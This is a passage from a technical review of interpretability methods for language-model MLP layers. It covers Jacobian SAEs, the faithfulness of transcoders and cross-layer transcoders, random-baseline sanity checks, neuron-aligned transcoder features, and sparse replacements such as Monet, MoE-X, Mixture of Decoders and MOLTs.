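where $W_{\text{enc}}^{y}$ contains only the encoder vectors of the active output units and $W_{\text{dec}}^{x}$ only the decoder vectors of the active input units. Training the pair took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

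In Pythia-410M, setting $\lambda$ to around 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser, while the model's loss was only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs. AutoInterp scores stayed about the same, whereas the earlier attempt produced polysemantic units. At larger $\lambda$, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE.

Farnik and colleagues then repeated the training on a copy of the language model with random weights. Its Jacobians were much less sparse, and the penalty increased their sparsity less. The sparse connections therefore depend at least partly on something the model learned, not only on the penalty. AutoInterp scores are less good at distinguishing trained models from random ones. The paper cites earlier work in which ordinary SAEs scored about as well on random transformers as on trained ones.

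A derivative describes only small changes, so a connection could seem absent but still matter when a unit switches off. To check this, the researchers subtracted 1 from the activations of input units, which had a median of 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs, the output unit changed by almost exactly as much as the derivative predicted. This supports using the derivative, although the figure probably includes many pairs in which the derivative was near zero and the output did not change. The relationship was also linear more often than with ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to select units with simpler relationships between them.

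A Jacobian still depends on the text, because $\sigma'$ does. Jacobian SAEs can show that an output feature was computed from a few input features on a given token, but they lack the fixed connection strengths of a transcoder. Farnik and colleagues see the two methods as answers to different questions and know of no meaningful way to compare them numerically. They could generally interpret the pairs of units with the largest derivatives, but they consider interpreting such pairs properly a subtle problem that they have not solved. Their method covers only one MLP layer at a time and does not yet apply to attention.

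## Whether sparse copies show what the original MLP computes

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately, with units that are easy to describe, and still compute that output differently from the original layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the algorithm can't be identified from the result alone. This is less of a problem for an SAE because it doesn't model a computation. A transcoder with a different mechanism may also behave differently from the original layer on unfamiliar text.

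Copying one layer at a time limits how far a transcoder's computation can diverge from the original MLP's, since each transcoder has to match the model's real activations after a single layer. But a transcoder could still match those activations through a different mechanism.

### A copy that memorises

The original layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU neurons per number:

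$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for about 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra unit, which adds

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This unit recognises $p$ and outputs $p$, although the original layer does not treat $p$ specially. The sparsity penalty explains why it forms. A faithful copy needs three active units on $p$, whereas the new unit can handle it alone. Such units appeared only when the data contained a repeated input and training also penalised activity.

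With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the unit gives the right output for $p$. But it makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs, whereas in the original each depends only on the corresponding input. If the third input falls to 0.5, the unit's contribution to each of these outputs falls to 0.5, while the original gives $(1, 1, 0.5)$.

The difference is visible in the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective. To save compute, he estimated it by multiplying both matrices by random vectors. This change to the objective removed the memorising unit, though some other units remained slightly inaccurate. He calls the work very preliminary. Language models probably also memorise some repeated text, and in those cases a memorising unit would be correct.

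### Shortcuts across layers

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the model's mechanism, because its units can write to several later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a hand-built network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Inputs are $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ. One of them is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, which outputs 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron in the second layer adds up the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

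The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder and separate per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The per-layer version used the intermediate results in its second layer, as the original network does, but the cross-layer version had no active units in that layer. Instead, eight units in its first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them activated on the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers of the original network destroys the answer, so the cross-layer circuit leaves out a step that the network depends on.

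The sparsity penalty can encourage this kind of shortcut. The JumpReLU version uses the length of a unit's concatenated decoder vectors, so a unit that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate units count as 4. With TopK, the extra decoder vectors don't count towards the sparsity limit. Training therefore favours early units that write to many layers over new units in each layer.

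In GPT2-small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer circuits came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same prediction. One example is the word "sell" in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The cross-layer circuit suggested pure memorisation, but the per-layer circuit included units for lists of present-tense verbs that the cross-layer circuit lacked. These units fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 newly written prompts with such lists, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" in the MIT licence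 and had a similar effect in an invented licence. This is good evidence that the model represents something general about verb forms here, but it does not settle how much of the prediction is memorised. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account could be correct here.

One reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test, but argued that faithfulness requires more. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, so a description of how one works would be wrong about the other. Their preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder separately, which they had not yet tried. Another reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and seen little change in how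 activity was distributed across layers.

### A test with a known answer

Because the TinyStories model called the Sparse Transformer has only eight active neurons per MLP layer, its MLP neurons can serve as known units for testing sparse copies. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on its middle layer and checked how well each recovered the layer's neurons. Both copies had 8,192 units with eight active at a time, the same as the layer.

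They measured recovery by the mean of the best matches. Let $v_i$ be the output vector of true neuron $i$ and $d_j$ the decoder vector of learned unit $j$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(v_i, d_j),$$

so for each true neuron one finds the most similar learned vector, then averages the similarities. If the true vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the learned ones are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the best matches are 1 and 0.8, and the score is 0.9.

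| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Reconstruction error (NMSE) | 0.010 | 0.038 |

The transcoder is clearly better, but 0.709 is far from full recovery. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between a true vector and its closest match. A transcoder that merged neurons in pairs could get the same score, because a learned vector halfway between two perpendicular true vectors has a similarity of 0.71 to both. Even with 8,192 random vectors in the model's 256 dimensions, the best match for a given vector would have a similarity of roughly 0.23.

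The test may favour transcoders, because the layer has exactly the form a TopK transcoder assumes and a transcoder with the right weights could reproduce it perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the layer also has the form an SAE assumes, because every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192. They repeated the comparison with 4 and 16 active units and with two other sparsity rules, so that the transcoder no longer matched the layer exactly. The transcoder still scored at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE each time.

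This answers only part of the objection. Even if the SAE's decoder held the right vectors, its encoder would have to identify which eight were active from their sum, and a single linear map followed by TopK may not be able to do that. The original layer selects its active neurons by applying exactly this kind of map to its input, which the transcoder also receives. The variations also left the number of units and the general form of the transcoder unchanged. The result is good evidence that transcoders recover a sparse layer better than SAEs do, but it does not show that an ordinary MLP layer contains a similar set of sparse units.

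### How well random units score

The SAE in this test explained 96 per cent of the variance, although most of its vectors were far from the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between variance explained and feature recovery, using artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

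They also compared fully trained SAEs on real model activations with versions in which either the units' directions or their activation patterns were constrained to random values. These baselines did almost as well:

| | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Sparse probing tests how well a few units can detect a given property of the text, and causal editing tests whether changing units has the intended effect on the model. The trained SAEs may have found something real, but the comparison shows that such scores cannot establish this, because units with largely arbitrary directions or activations can get them too. For instance, a fixed random direction may happen to lie closest to one group of similar activations, and the passages that activate it would then have something in common.

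*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* had already raised the same doubt by randomising the language model instead. SAEs often scored about as well on random Pythia models as on trained ones. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one participant called the results valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. The paper's three example units from random models each responded to a single token. Such units are easy to describe, and even a random model gives each token its own embedding. This reply weakens the conclusion about random models, but it doesn't address the later finding about random SAE baselines.

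### Transcoder units that match neurons

If interpretability scores can't show which units are real, researchers can look for units that correspond to something in the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the units of 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the MLP layers that the transcoders copy, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of its input. If $g$ and $u$ are the readings along the directions $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, the activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$. It can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g) \approx g$ and the activation is about $gu$, which changes fastest along

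$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}.$$

When $g$ and $u$ are equally large, this direction is $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if both are positive and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if only $u$ is negative. Each half of the neuron therefore has one main input direction, which researchers can compare with a transcoder unit's encoder vector.

They call a transcoder unit a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. Chance matches at this level are practically impossible because random vectors in thousands of dimensions typically have similarities of a few hundredths. The table gives results for a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6.

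| Model | Neuron features as share of units | As share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |

The second column is much higher because neuron features fire more than ten times as often as other units on average. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, the two models the researchers examined layer by layer, neuron features are rare in the early layers and become common around the middle. A neuron feature matches its neuron only approximately. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, on a subset of the same contexts, so the transcoder may still make the neuron's meaning cleaner.

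Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested whether the remaining units reflect anything stable in the model. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders on that layer, identical except for their random starting weights, and counted a unit as shared if the other run contained a close match. With 32,000 units, 9,800 were shared, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million units, only 22,000 were shared, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. Making the transcoder about 30 times wider therefore only slightly more than doubled the number of shared units. But many shared units were not neuron features, and the researchers did not investigate features that recurred only approximately. Neuron features also accounted for just 13 to 25 per cent of activations in these transcoders, so their dominance in the published ones depends partly on the training method.

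In the same layer, the second test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same value, while all the other units together gave only about 0.05. Results were similar in other late layers and in larger Gemma models, except in the last few layers.

Olah's note suggests caution here, because a correct account of a feature spread over several neurons need not match the whole Jacobian. Suppose a feature activates ten neurons equally, and their input vectors are at right angles to each other, as are their output vectors. A transcoder that represents the feature with a single unit has a Jacobian similarity of only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, whereas copying all ten neurons would give 1. The test therefore favours copying neurons over finding features in superposition, which is what transcoders are supposed to do.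 It also measures only the response to small changes, not what happens when researchers intervene on a unit.

In the third test, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how far each encoder vector had moved from its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 units, neuron features ended almost perpendicular to their starting directions. The other units had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs, which means that much of what they detect depends on the random initialization. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most active units moved substantially whether or not they resembled neurons.

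When the researchers started the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead, 92 per cent of units still had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11 per cent from a random start. Training also reached the same reconstruction loss sooner. Units evidently tend to stay near their starting point, so a high share of neuron features after such a start is not independent evidence that neurons are the right units.

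### Using the neurons directly

If many transcoder units are close to neurons, one could use the neurons themselves and keep only the most active ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this with roughly 32 to 128 neurons per token. Simply setting the others to zero worked badly, with a reconstruction error above 1 in Gemma 3 4B. They therefore multiplied the pruned layer's output $y$ by a trained matrix:

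$$\hat y = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b.$$

With this correction, the pruned neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, measured by KL divergence, though transcoders still had lower reconstruction error. Adding a skip connection and a further correction for each neuron reduced the pruned neurons' reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

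The comparison of KL divergence is slightly uneven because the correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while the published transcoders were used unchanged. Similar fine-tuning might have improved the transcoders too. In attribution graphs, which trace how units contribute to a prediction, the published Gemma transcoders accounted for more of the prediction than neurons did at the usual levels of sparsity, but the TopK transcoders did not.

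Neurons matched or beat transcoders on sparse probing across 113 classification tasks in all eight models. Transcoders were better at specific concepts, such as common word pairs like "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such pairs, choosing the single unit that best distinguished each pair from similar text. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the right pair in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoders and 0.0 per cent for neurons. The neurons still separated the pairs from the similar text well, which shows that a unit can score well on probing even when it responds most strongly to something else.

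The size of this advantage depends heavily on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with an objective that also scores smaller subsets of its units matched 21.7 per cent of the pairs, compared with 2.6 per cent for a plain TopK transcoder and 0.6 per cent for the neurons.

Arora and colleagues used neurons without any learned dictionary or trained correction. Their main task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", using Llama 3.1 8B. To evaluate a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measured the remaining preference $m$ for the correct form over the wrong one:

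$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $m_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ from a model with every unit set to its average. A perfect circuit again scores 1. They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit.

Earlier work compared SAE units with the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, which are a poor baseline because the output has no preferred axes. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons in the hidden layer instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE units. The remaining difference disappeared when they also used RelP instead of integrated gradients to estimate each unit's effect. Integrated gradients averages gradients at several points between two inputs, while RelP treats each nonlinear step as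 multiplication by a constant fixed for the input and needs only one backward pass through the model.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the verb form, and about 200 gave almost perfect results on both tests. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

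These circuits show that a behaviour can depend on few neurons, but each of those neurons may still have several meanings. A neuron that is essential for choosing a verb form can also respond to something unrelated in other text. The verb sentences also follow four simple templates, and the comparison was with SAEs rather than transcoders. Learned units still score higher than neurons on AutoInterp tests. Paulo and colleagues report that the gap is large for SAE units, even when the test counts only the most active neurons in a layer.

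One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's own examples supports the case for learned units. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, and no neuron was dedicated to the colour. The transcoder had cleaner "red" units, each combining two to four neurons. When such a unit was active, the activations of a neuron it combined formed a cluster separate from that neuron's activations in unrelated uses.

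These results contradict the strong version of the premise behind sparse copies, which is that dense neurons are too polysemantic for tracing computations. In the later layers of current models, strongly active neurons can support small, accurate circuits, and many of the most active transcoder units resemble these neurons. Neurons are a weaker basis in early layers, for narrow concepts and at weak activations, where their meanings are more mixed. A transcoder can help in those cases, but even if a unit is easy to describe, separate evidence is needed that the model uses it. For example, the unit might recur across training runs, or changing the corresponding activity in the original model might have the expected effect.

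## Experts and linear maps as the sparse units

A transcoder unit, like a neuron, can write in only one direction, so a layer may need many units to turn different inputs into different outputs. A larger unit that transforms its input could handle many of these cases by itself. Layers built from such units compute

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, f_i(x),$$

where the gates $g_i(x)$ are zero for all but a few units on any one token. If every $f_i$ is a constant vector, this is a transcoder. In a mixture of experts, $f_i$ is a small MLP with its own neurons. It can also be a linear map, which multiplies its input by a matrix.

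A linear map can describe arithmetic more efficiently than transcoder units can. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder units for very specific sums, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, call this a lookup table and consider it an inefficient description. They point to other work suggesting that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic.

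Suppose a model represents a last digit $a$ as a point on a circle, at an angle of $36a$ degrees. Adding 6 then means rotating the point by 216 degrees. The digit 9 is at 324 degrees, and the rotation takes it to 540, which is equivalent to 180, the angle for 5. One linear map, active whenever the second number ends in 6, can perform this rotation for every first digit. Ten such maps cover all the sums of last digits, whereas a lookup table made of transcoder units needs 100 units, or 55 if each unit handles both orders of a pair. With a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, each map takes about $5d$ weights ($4d$ for the rotation and $d$ for the gate) and each transcoder unit takes $2d$. The ten maps need about $50d$ weights in total, compared with at least $110d$ for the table.

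### Monet's 262,144 experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, trained language models of 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters with 262,144 experts in each MLP layer. Storing so many separate experts would take too much memory, so they assembled them from shared parts. In one version, a layer has 512 input matrices $U_i$ and 512 output matrices $V_j$, and every pair makes an expert:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j .$$

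This gives $512^2 = 262{,}144$ experts, while the parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts. A second version pairs the left and right halves of small MLPs instead.

One router scores the first parts and another scores the second parts. Each keeps its highest scores, and an expert's gate is the product of its two scores. If $U_3$ scores 0.6 and $V_8$ scores 0.5, expert (3, 8) has a gate of 0.3. Two extra terms in the training objective encourage roughly equal use of all the parts and confident routing on each token.

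The experts are only partly independent. Each $U_i$ belongs to 512 experts, and a pair of routers always activates every combination of the chosen $U_i$ and $V_j$.

To judge whether experts were monosemantic, Park and colleagues looked at the tokens with the highest routing scores. One expert responded to chemical formulas and another to the names of US states. They also present two experts that respond to "Bay", one in place names and the other in "Bayesian", as evidence that experts distinguish between contexts. But in seven of the ten examples for the place-name expert, the token is "Water", in names such as "Portland Water Bureau". The label "Bay Areas" therefore does not cover most of what activates it.

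The removal experiments are better evidence. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. They then deleted each subject's experts and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Averaged over the subjects, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points in the target subject and 0.2 points in the others. The effect ranged from 5.5 points in chemistry to 0.4 in the catch-all category "other". These losses are small, but Monet models with 1.4 billion parameters answer only about 34 or 35 per cent of MMLU questions correctly and guessing gives 25, so accuracy had little room to fall.

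Deleting the experts for a programming language had a much larger effect. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programming tasks that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Same language | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
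| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |

This shows that groups of experts hold knowledge that the model can lose without losing much else, but each expert may still have more than one meaning. For example, an expert in the Python group could serve several unrelated purposes within Python.

Park and colleagues also deleted experts whose routing scores correlated with toxic output. Removing 4.1 per cent of the experts lowered a measure of the worst toxicity from 0.80 to 0.66 and left average benchmark accuracy at 47.8 per cent. Removing 14.4 per cent lowered toxicity to 0.55 and accuracy to 46.7 per cent.

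For comparison, they suppressed subject-specific SAE units in Gemma 2. Accuracy on business questions fell by 7.7 to 9.6 points, whichever subject they targeted. Most of this drop evidently came from inserting the SAEs rather than from removing knowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well SAE units separate subjects.

Monet scores slightly lower than an ordinary Llama-style model trained on the same amount of text. Across eight benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, the better 4.1-billion-parameter version of Monet averaged 51.1 per cent, while the 3.8-billion-parameter Llama-style model averaged 52.0. With five examples in the prompt, the gap was 1.7 points.

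### Sparse neurons inside the experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a mixture of experts is already a wide MLP with many inactive neurons. Concatenating the neurons of all the experts and multiplying each neuron's activation by its expert's gate gives a single hidden layer, where a gate of zero switches off all of that expert's neurons.

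However, an ordinary expert can use nearly all its neurons at once, and the router is trained only to improve predictions. Yang and colleagues changed both in their model, MoE-X. Their experts use ReLU, which sets many activations to zero, and the router estimates how many neurons will fire in each expert and selects the experts with the fewest.

Counting the active neurons directly would require running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid. The router instead treats the weights in an expert as random draws. For input entry $x_i$, let $m_i$ and $s_i^2$ be the mean and variance of the corresponding weights across the expert's neurons. A neuron's input before the ReLU then has mean $\mu = \sum_i m_i x_i$ and variance $\sigma^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 x_i^2$, so the expected share of active neurons is

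$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu/\sigma$ is −1 for one expert and 0 for another, the router expects 16 per cent of the first expert's neurons to fire and 50 per cent of the second's, and prefers the first. This rule doesn't directly measure whether an expert is relevant. An expert with no active neurons would rank highest while contributing nothing, so only the language-modelling objective can prevent this.

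They chose the design after training small transformers on records of chess games, where the position on the board provides known features. For each property of the position, they found the neuron that detected it best and recorded its F1 score, which combines how many cases a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The average was 0.53 for a model whose hidden layer was 16 times as wide as its residual stream, and 0.45 for an SAE on a model whose hidden layer was 4 times as wide. The two had similar total parameter counts. Sparser activations usually raised the score, although the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

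The score is biased towards wider layers because they offer more candidates for the best neuron. It could therefore rise even if the typical neuron became no cleaner. Yang and colleagues report that the finished MoE-X had better perplexity than GPT-2 and was more interpretable than SAEs.

### Whether ordinary experts are polysemantic

Many current language models use mixtures of experts for efficiency. If sparse routing were enough to produce monosemantic units, these models' experts should already be easy to interpret. Park and colleagues applied the criterion they used for Monet to OLMoE, an ordinary model of this kind, and found no specialised experts for any MMLU subject. But OLMoE's experts might specialise in something other than academic subjects, such as grammar, which this test would not detect.

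*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense MLPs, and that the difference grows as the share of active experts falls. The toy networks in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also became more monosemantic with experts, at a comparable loss. These networks were trained on artificial data, so the result may not hold for language models.

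A third possibility is to look at what the experts write. An ordinary expert can write to every entry of the residual stream, so the outputs of two specialised experts mix when the layer adds them. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 768 experts sole use of one entry of the layer's 768-number output. Each expert reads the whole residual stream and returns a single number, and 38 experts are active on each token.

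They scored each output entry by how much better its own description fitted new examples than other entries' descriptions did. The average was 0.523 for their model, 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for an ordinary mixture of experts. This is compatible with the finding about neurons, since an ordinary mixture could have cleaner neurons and still mix their contributions in its output. The scores come from one checkpoint of each small model.

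In a case study, Mankash and colleagues recorded seven entries while their model processed "A right angle is 90", then added them while it processed "A rectangle has four". The predicted next word changed from "sides" to "degrees", so these entries affect the model's predictions in a recognisable way.

The ordinary mixture predicted text much better at roughly equal compute per token, with a cross-entropy of 2.22, compared with 2.417 for their model and 2.452 for the dense one. Giving each expert its own entry also removes the advantage that larger units started with, because an expert that returns one number can respond to a complicated condition but, like a neuron, can write in only one direction.

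### Mixture of Decoders

Experts can also serve as a replacement for a trained MLP. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, suspect, like Paulo and colleagues, that having so few active decoder vectors makes transcoders less accurate. Their Mixture of Decoders keeps a dense hidden layer $z(x)$, as wide as the original's, and makes the choice of output matrix sparse:

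$$\hat y = \sum_n a_n(x)\, W_n\, z(x), \qquad W_n = \mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D .$$

Only $K$ of the gates $a_n$ are non-zero. All experts share the matrix $D$, but expert $n$ multiplies each entry of $Dz$ by the matching entry of its own vector $c_n$. For example, if $Dz = (2, -1, 3)$ and $c_n = (1, 2, -1)$, expert $n$ outputs $(2, -2, -3)$.

This factorisation makes a very large number of experts practical. For a layer of Llama-3.2-3B, 86,000 separate output matrices would need 2.16 trillion parameters, while the factorised layer needs 604 million, about the same as a transcoder with 98,304 units. Oldfield and colleagues also prove that if no entry of $c_n$ is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, because $\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$ is then invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the rank. A single active expert can therefore write in as many independent directions as $D$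 allows.

Mixture of Decoders layers, transcoders and skip transcoders were trained on 480 million tokens to replace layers of GPT2-small, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B. The Mixture of Decoders preserved the models' predictions best at every sparsity level $K$ tested, and its loss was nearly the same across those levels. At the smallest values of $K$, its reconstruction error was up to ten times lower than a transcoder's.

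But two layers with equal $K$ can differ in complexity. With $K = 32$, a transcoder has 32 active neurons, while the Mixture of Decoders has 32 active experts and a dense hidden layer with thousands of neurons. The dense part could even do all the computation. If $D$ and the hidden layer matched the original MLP, and one expert with every entry of $c_n$ equal to 1 were always active, the layer would copy the MLP perfectly and the other experts would be unnecessary.

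Training does move some way towards this solution. Oldfield and colleagues found that their layers developed a shared expert that applies a common transformation to all tokens, while the rest specialise. They could also train layers without a shared expert, with slightly worse performance. The hidden layer remains dense in either case, and we can't tell from the gates what it computes.

The experts respond to recognisable properties. On 24 tests that used a single unit to detect properties such as a news article's topic or a programming language, they performed about as well as transcoder units. They seemed slightly worse on ten tests of attributes of people named in a text, such as occupation. Oldfield and colleagues also strengthened 100 experts one at a time while the model continued the phrase "Let's talk about". Two language models judged how fluent the continuations were and whether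 they shared a theme, and the trade-off between fluency and a shared theme was similar to that for transcoders. The gates are therefore about as informative as transcoder activations, but the low loss does not show that they account for more of the original computation.

### Sparse linear transforms and the difficulty of reading them

Lindsey and colleagues independently developed a similar layer, the sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. It has no shared dense hidden layer, and each transform acts directly on the residual stream:

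$$\hat y = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

The vector $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active. The matrix $V_t$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $U_t$ maps these to the transform's contribution to the output. In the rotation example, $r$ would be 2. Keeping $r$ below the width of the residual stream reduces the parameter count without forcing the transforms to share parameters. The best mixture for Claude 3.5 Haiku had $N$ transforms of rank 512, $2N$ of rank 256, and so on down to $16N$ of rank 32, so each group had about the same number of parameters. The sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the overall size of the transform's matrix. As in transcoders, this prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and scaling up the matrices to compensate.

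At a given L0, the smallest MOLTs had a lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In an 18-layer research model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially more similar to the original MLP's than the transcoders' were, and their similarity held up better as the layers grew. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and say that poor tuning may have limited the largest transcoders.

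Comparing by L0 again favors the larger units. Ten active transforms of rank 32 can write in up to 320 directions, while ten active transcoder units can write in at most ten. Matching total parameters makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't measure how much a person would have to read to understand one token. A similar difference in rank partly explains the transforms' higher Jacobian similarity, because a transcoder's Jacobian cannot have a rank above its L0.

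It is fairly easy to find out when a transform is active, but much harder to establish what it does. One transform was active on full stops and another on Spanish text, and Lindsey and colleagues judged these conditions about as interpretable as those for transcoder units. Unlike a transcoder unit, however, a transform has no fixed output vector, so its effect has no single label. There is also no natural way to divide its matrices into parts, since multiplying $U_t$ by any invertible matrix and $V_t$ by its inverse leaves their product unchanged.

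Lindsey and colleagues therefore used SAEs to label the features before and after the layer. They first calculated how strongly each transform connected every pair of features, but the resulting lists were hard to interpret, probably because of the same interference that makes connections between transcoder units hard to read. Looking only at connections in use on a particular prompt worked better. They built attribution graphs of SAE features and labelled each connection with the transforms that carried it.

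Some transforms seemed to perform recognisable computations, but others added little to the explanation. In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform that was itself active on France, which does not explain how the transform turns a country into its capital. Many other connections passed through transforms that responded to common words such as "is".

For now, MOLTs describe an MLP more accurately with fewer units, but each unit takes more work to explain. This tradeoff is worth making if one transform replaces many related cases with a rule that people can state, as in the rotation example. Lindsey and colleagues have not yet shown that MOLTs learn such a rule for addition.

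### When a dense layer has a sparse copy

These replacements would all fail if an MLP's output depended on every direction of its input in an unstructured way. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proposes that a sparse mixture of experts can approximate the dense MLPs in trained models well, and links this to the structure of the MLPs' inputs.

The main theorem assumes that every input combines at most $k$ vectors from a fixed dictionary $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of unit length, as SAEs suggest. If these vectors are nearly at right angles, a mixture of $m$ one-neuron experts with $k$ active can approximate any linear function $Ax$. The construction gives each dictionary vector its own expert, with $f_i(x) = kA v_i (v_i \cdot x)$, and sets the $k$ active gates to $1/k$. Their sum is

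$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} A v_i\,(v_i \cdot x) \approx Ax ,$$

and it is exact if the vectors are perfectly at right angles. In the simplest case, each input is one of the $d$ coordinate directions, and the task is to copy it. One active expert is enough, while a dense MLP needs at least $d$ neurons. An extension to certain polynomial functions requires experts with more neurons as the interactions between features become more complex, which is a theoretical reason to use units larger than a neuron.

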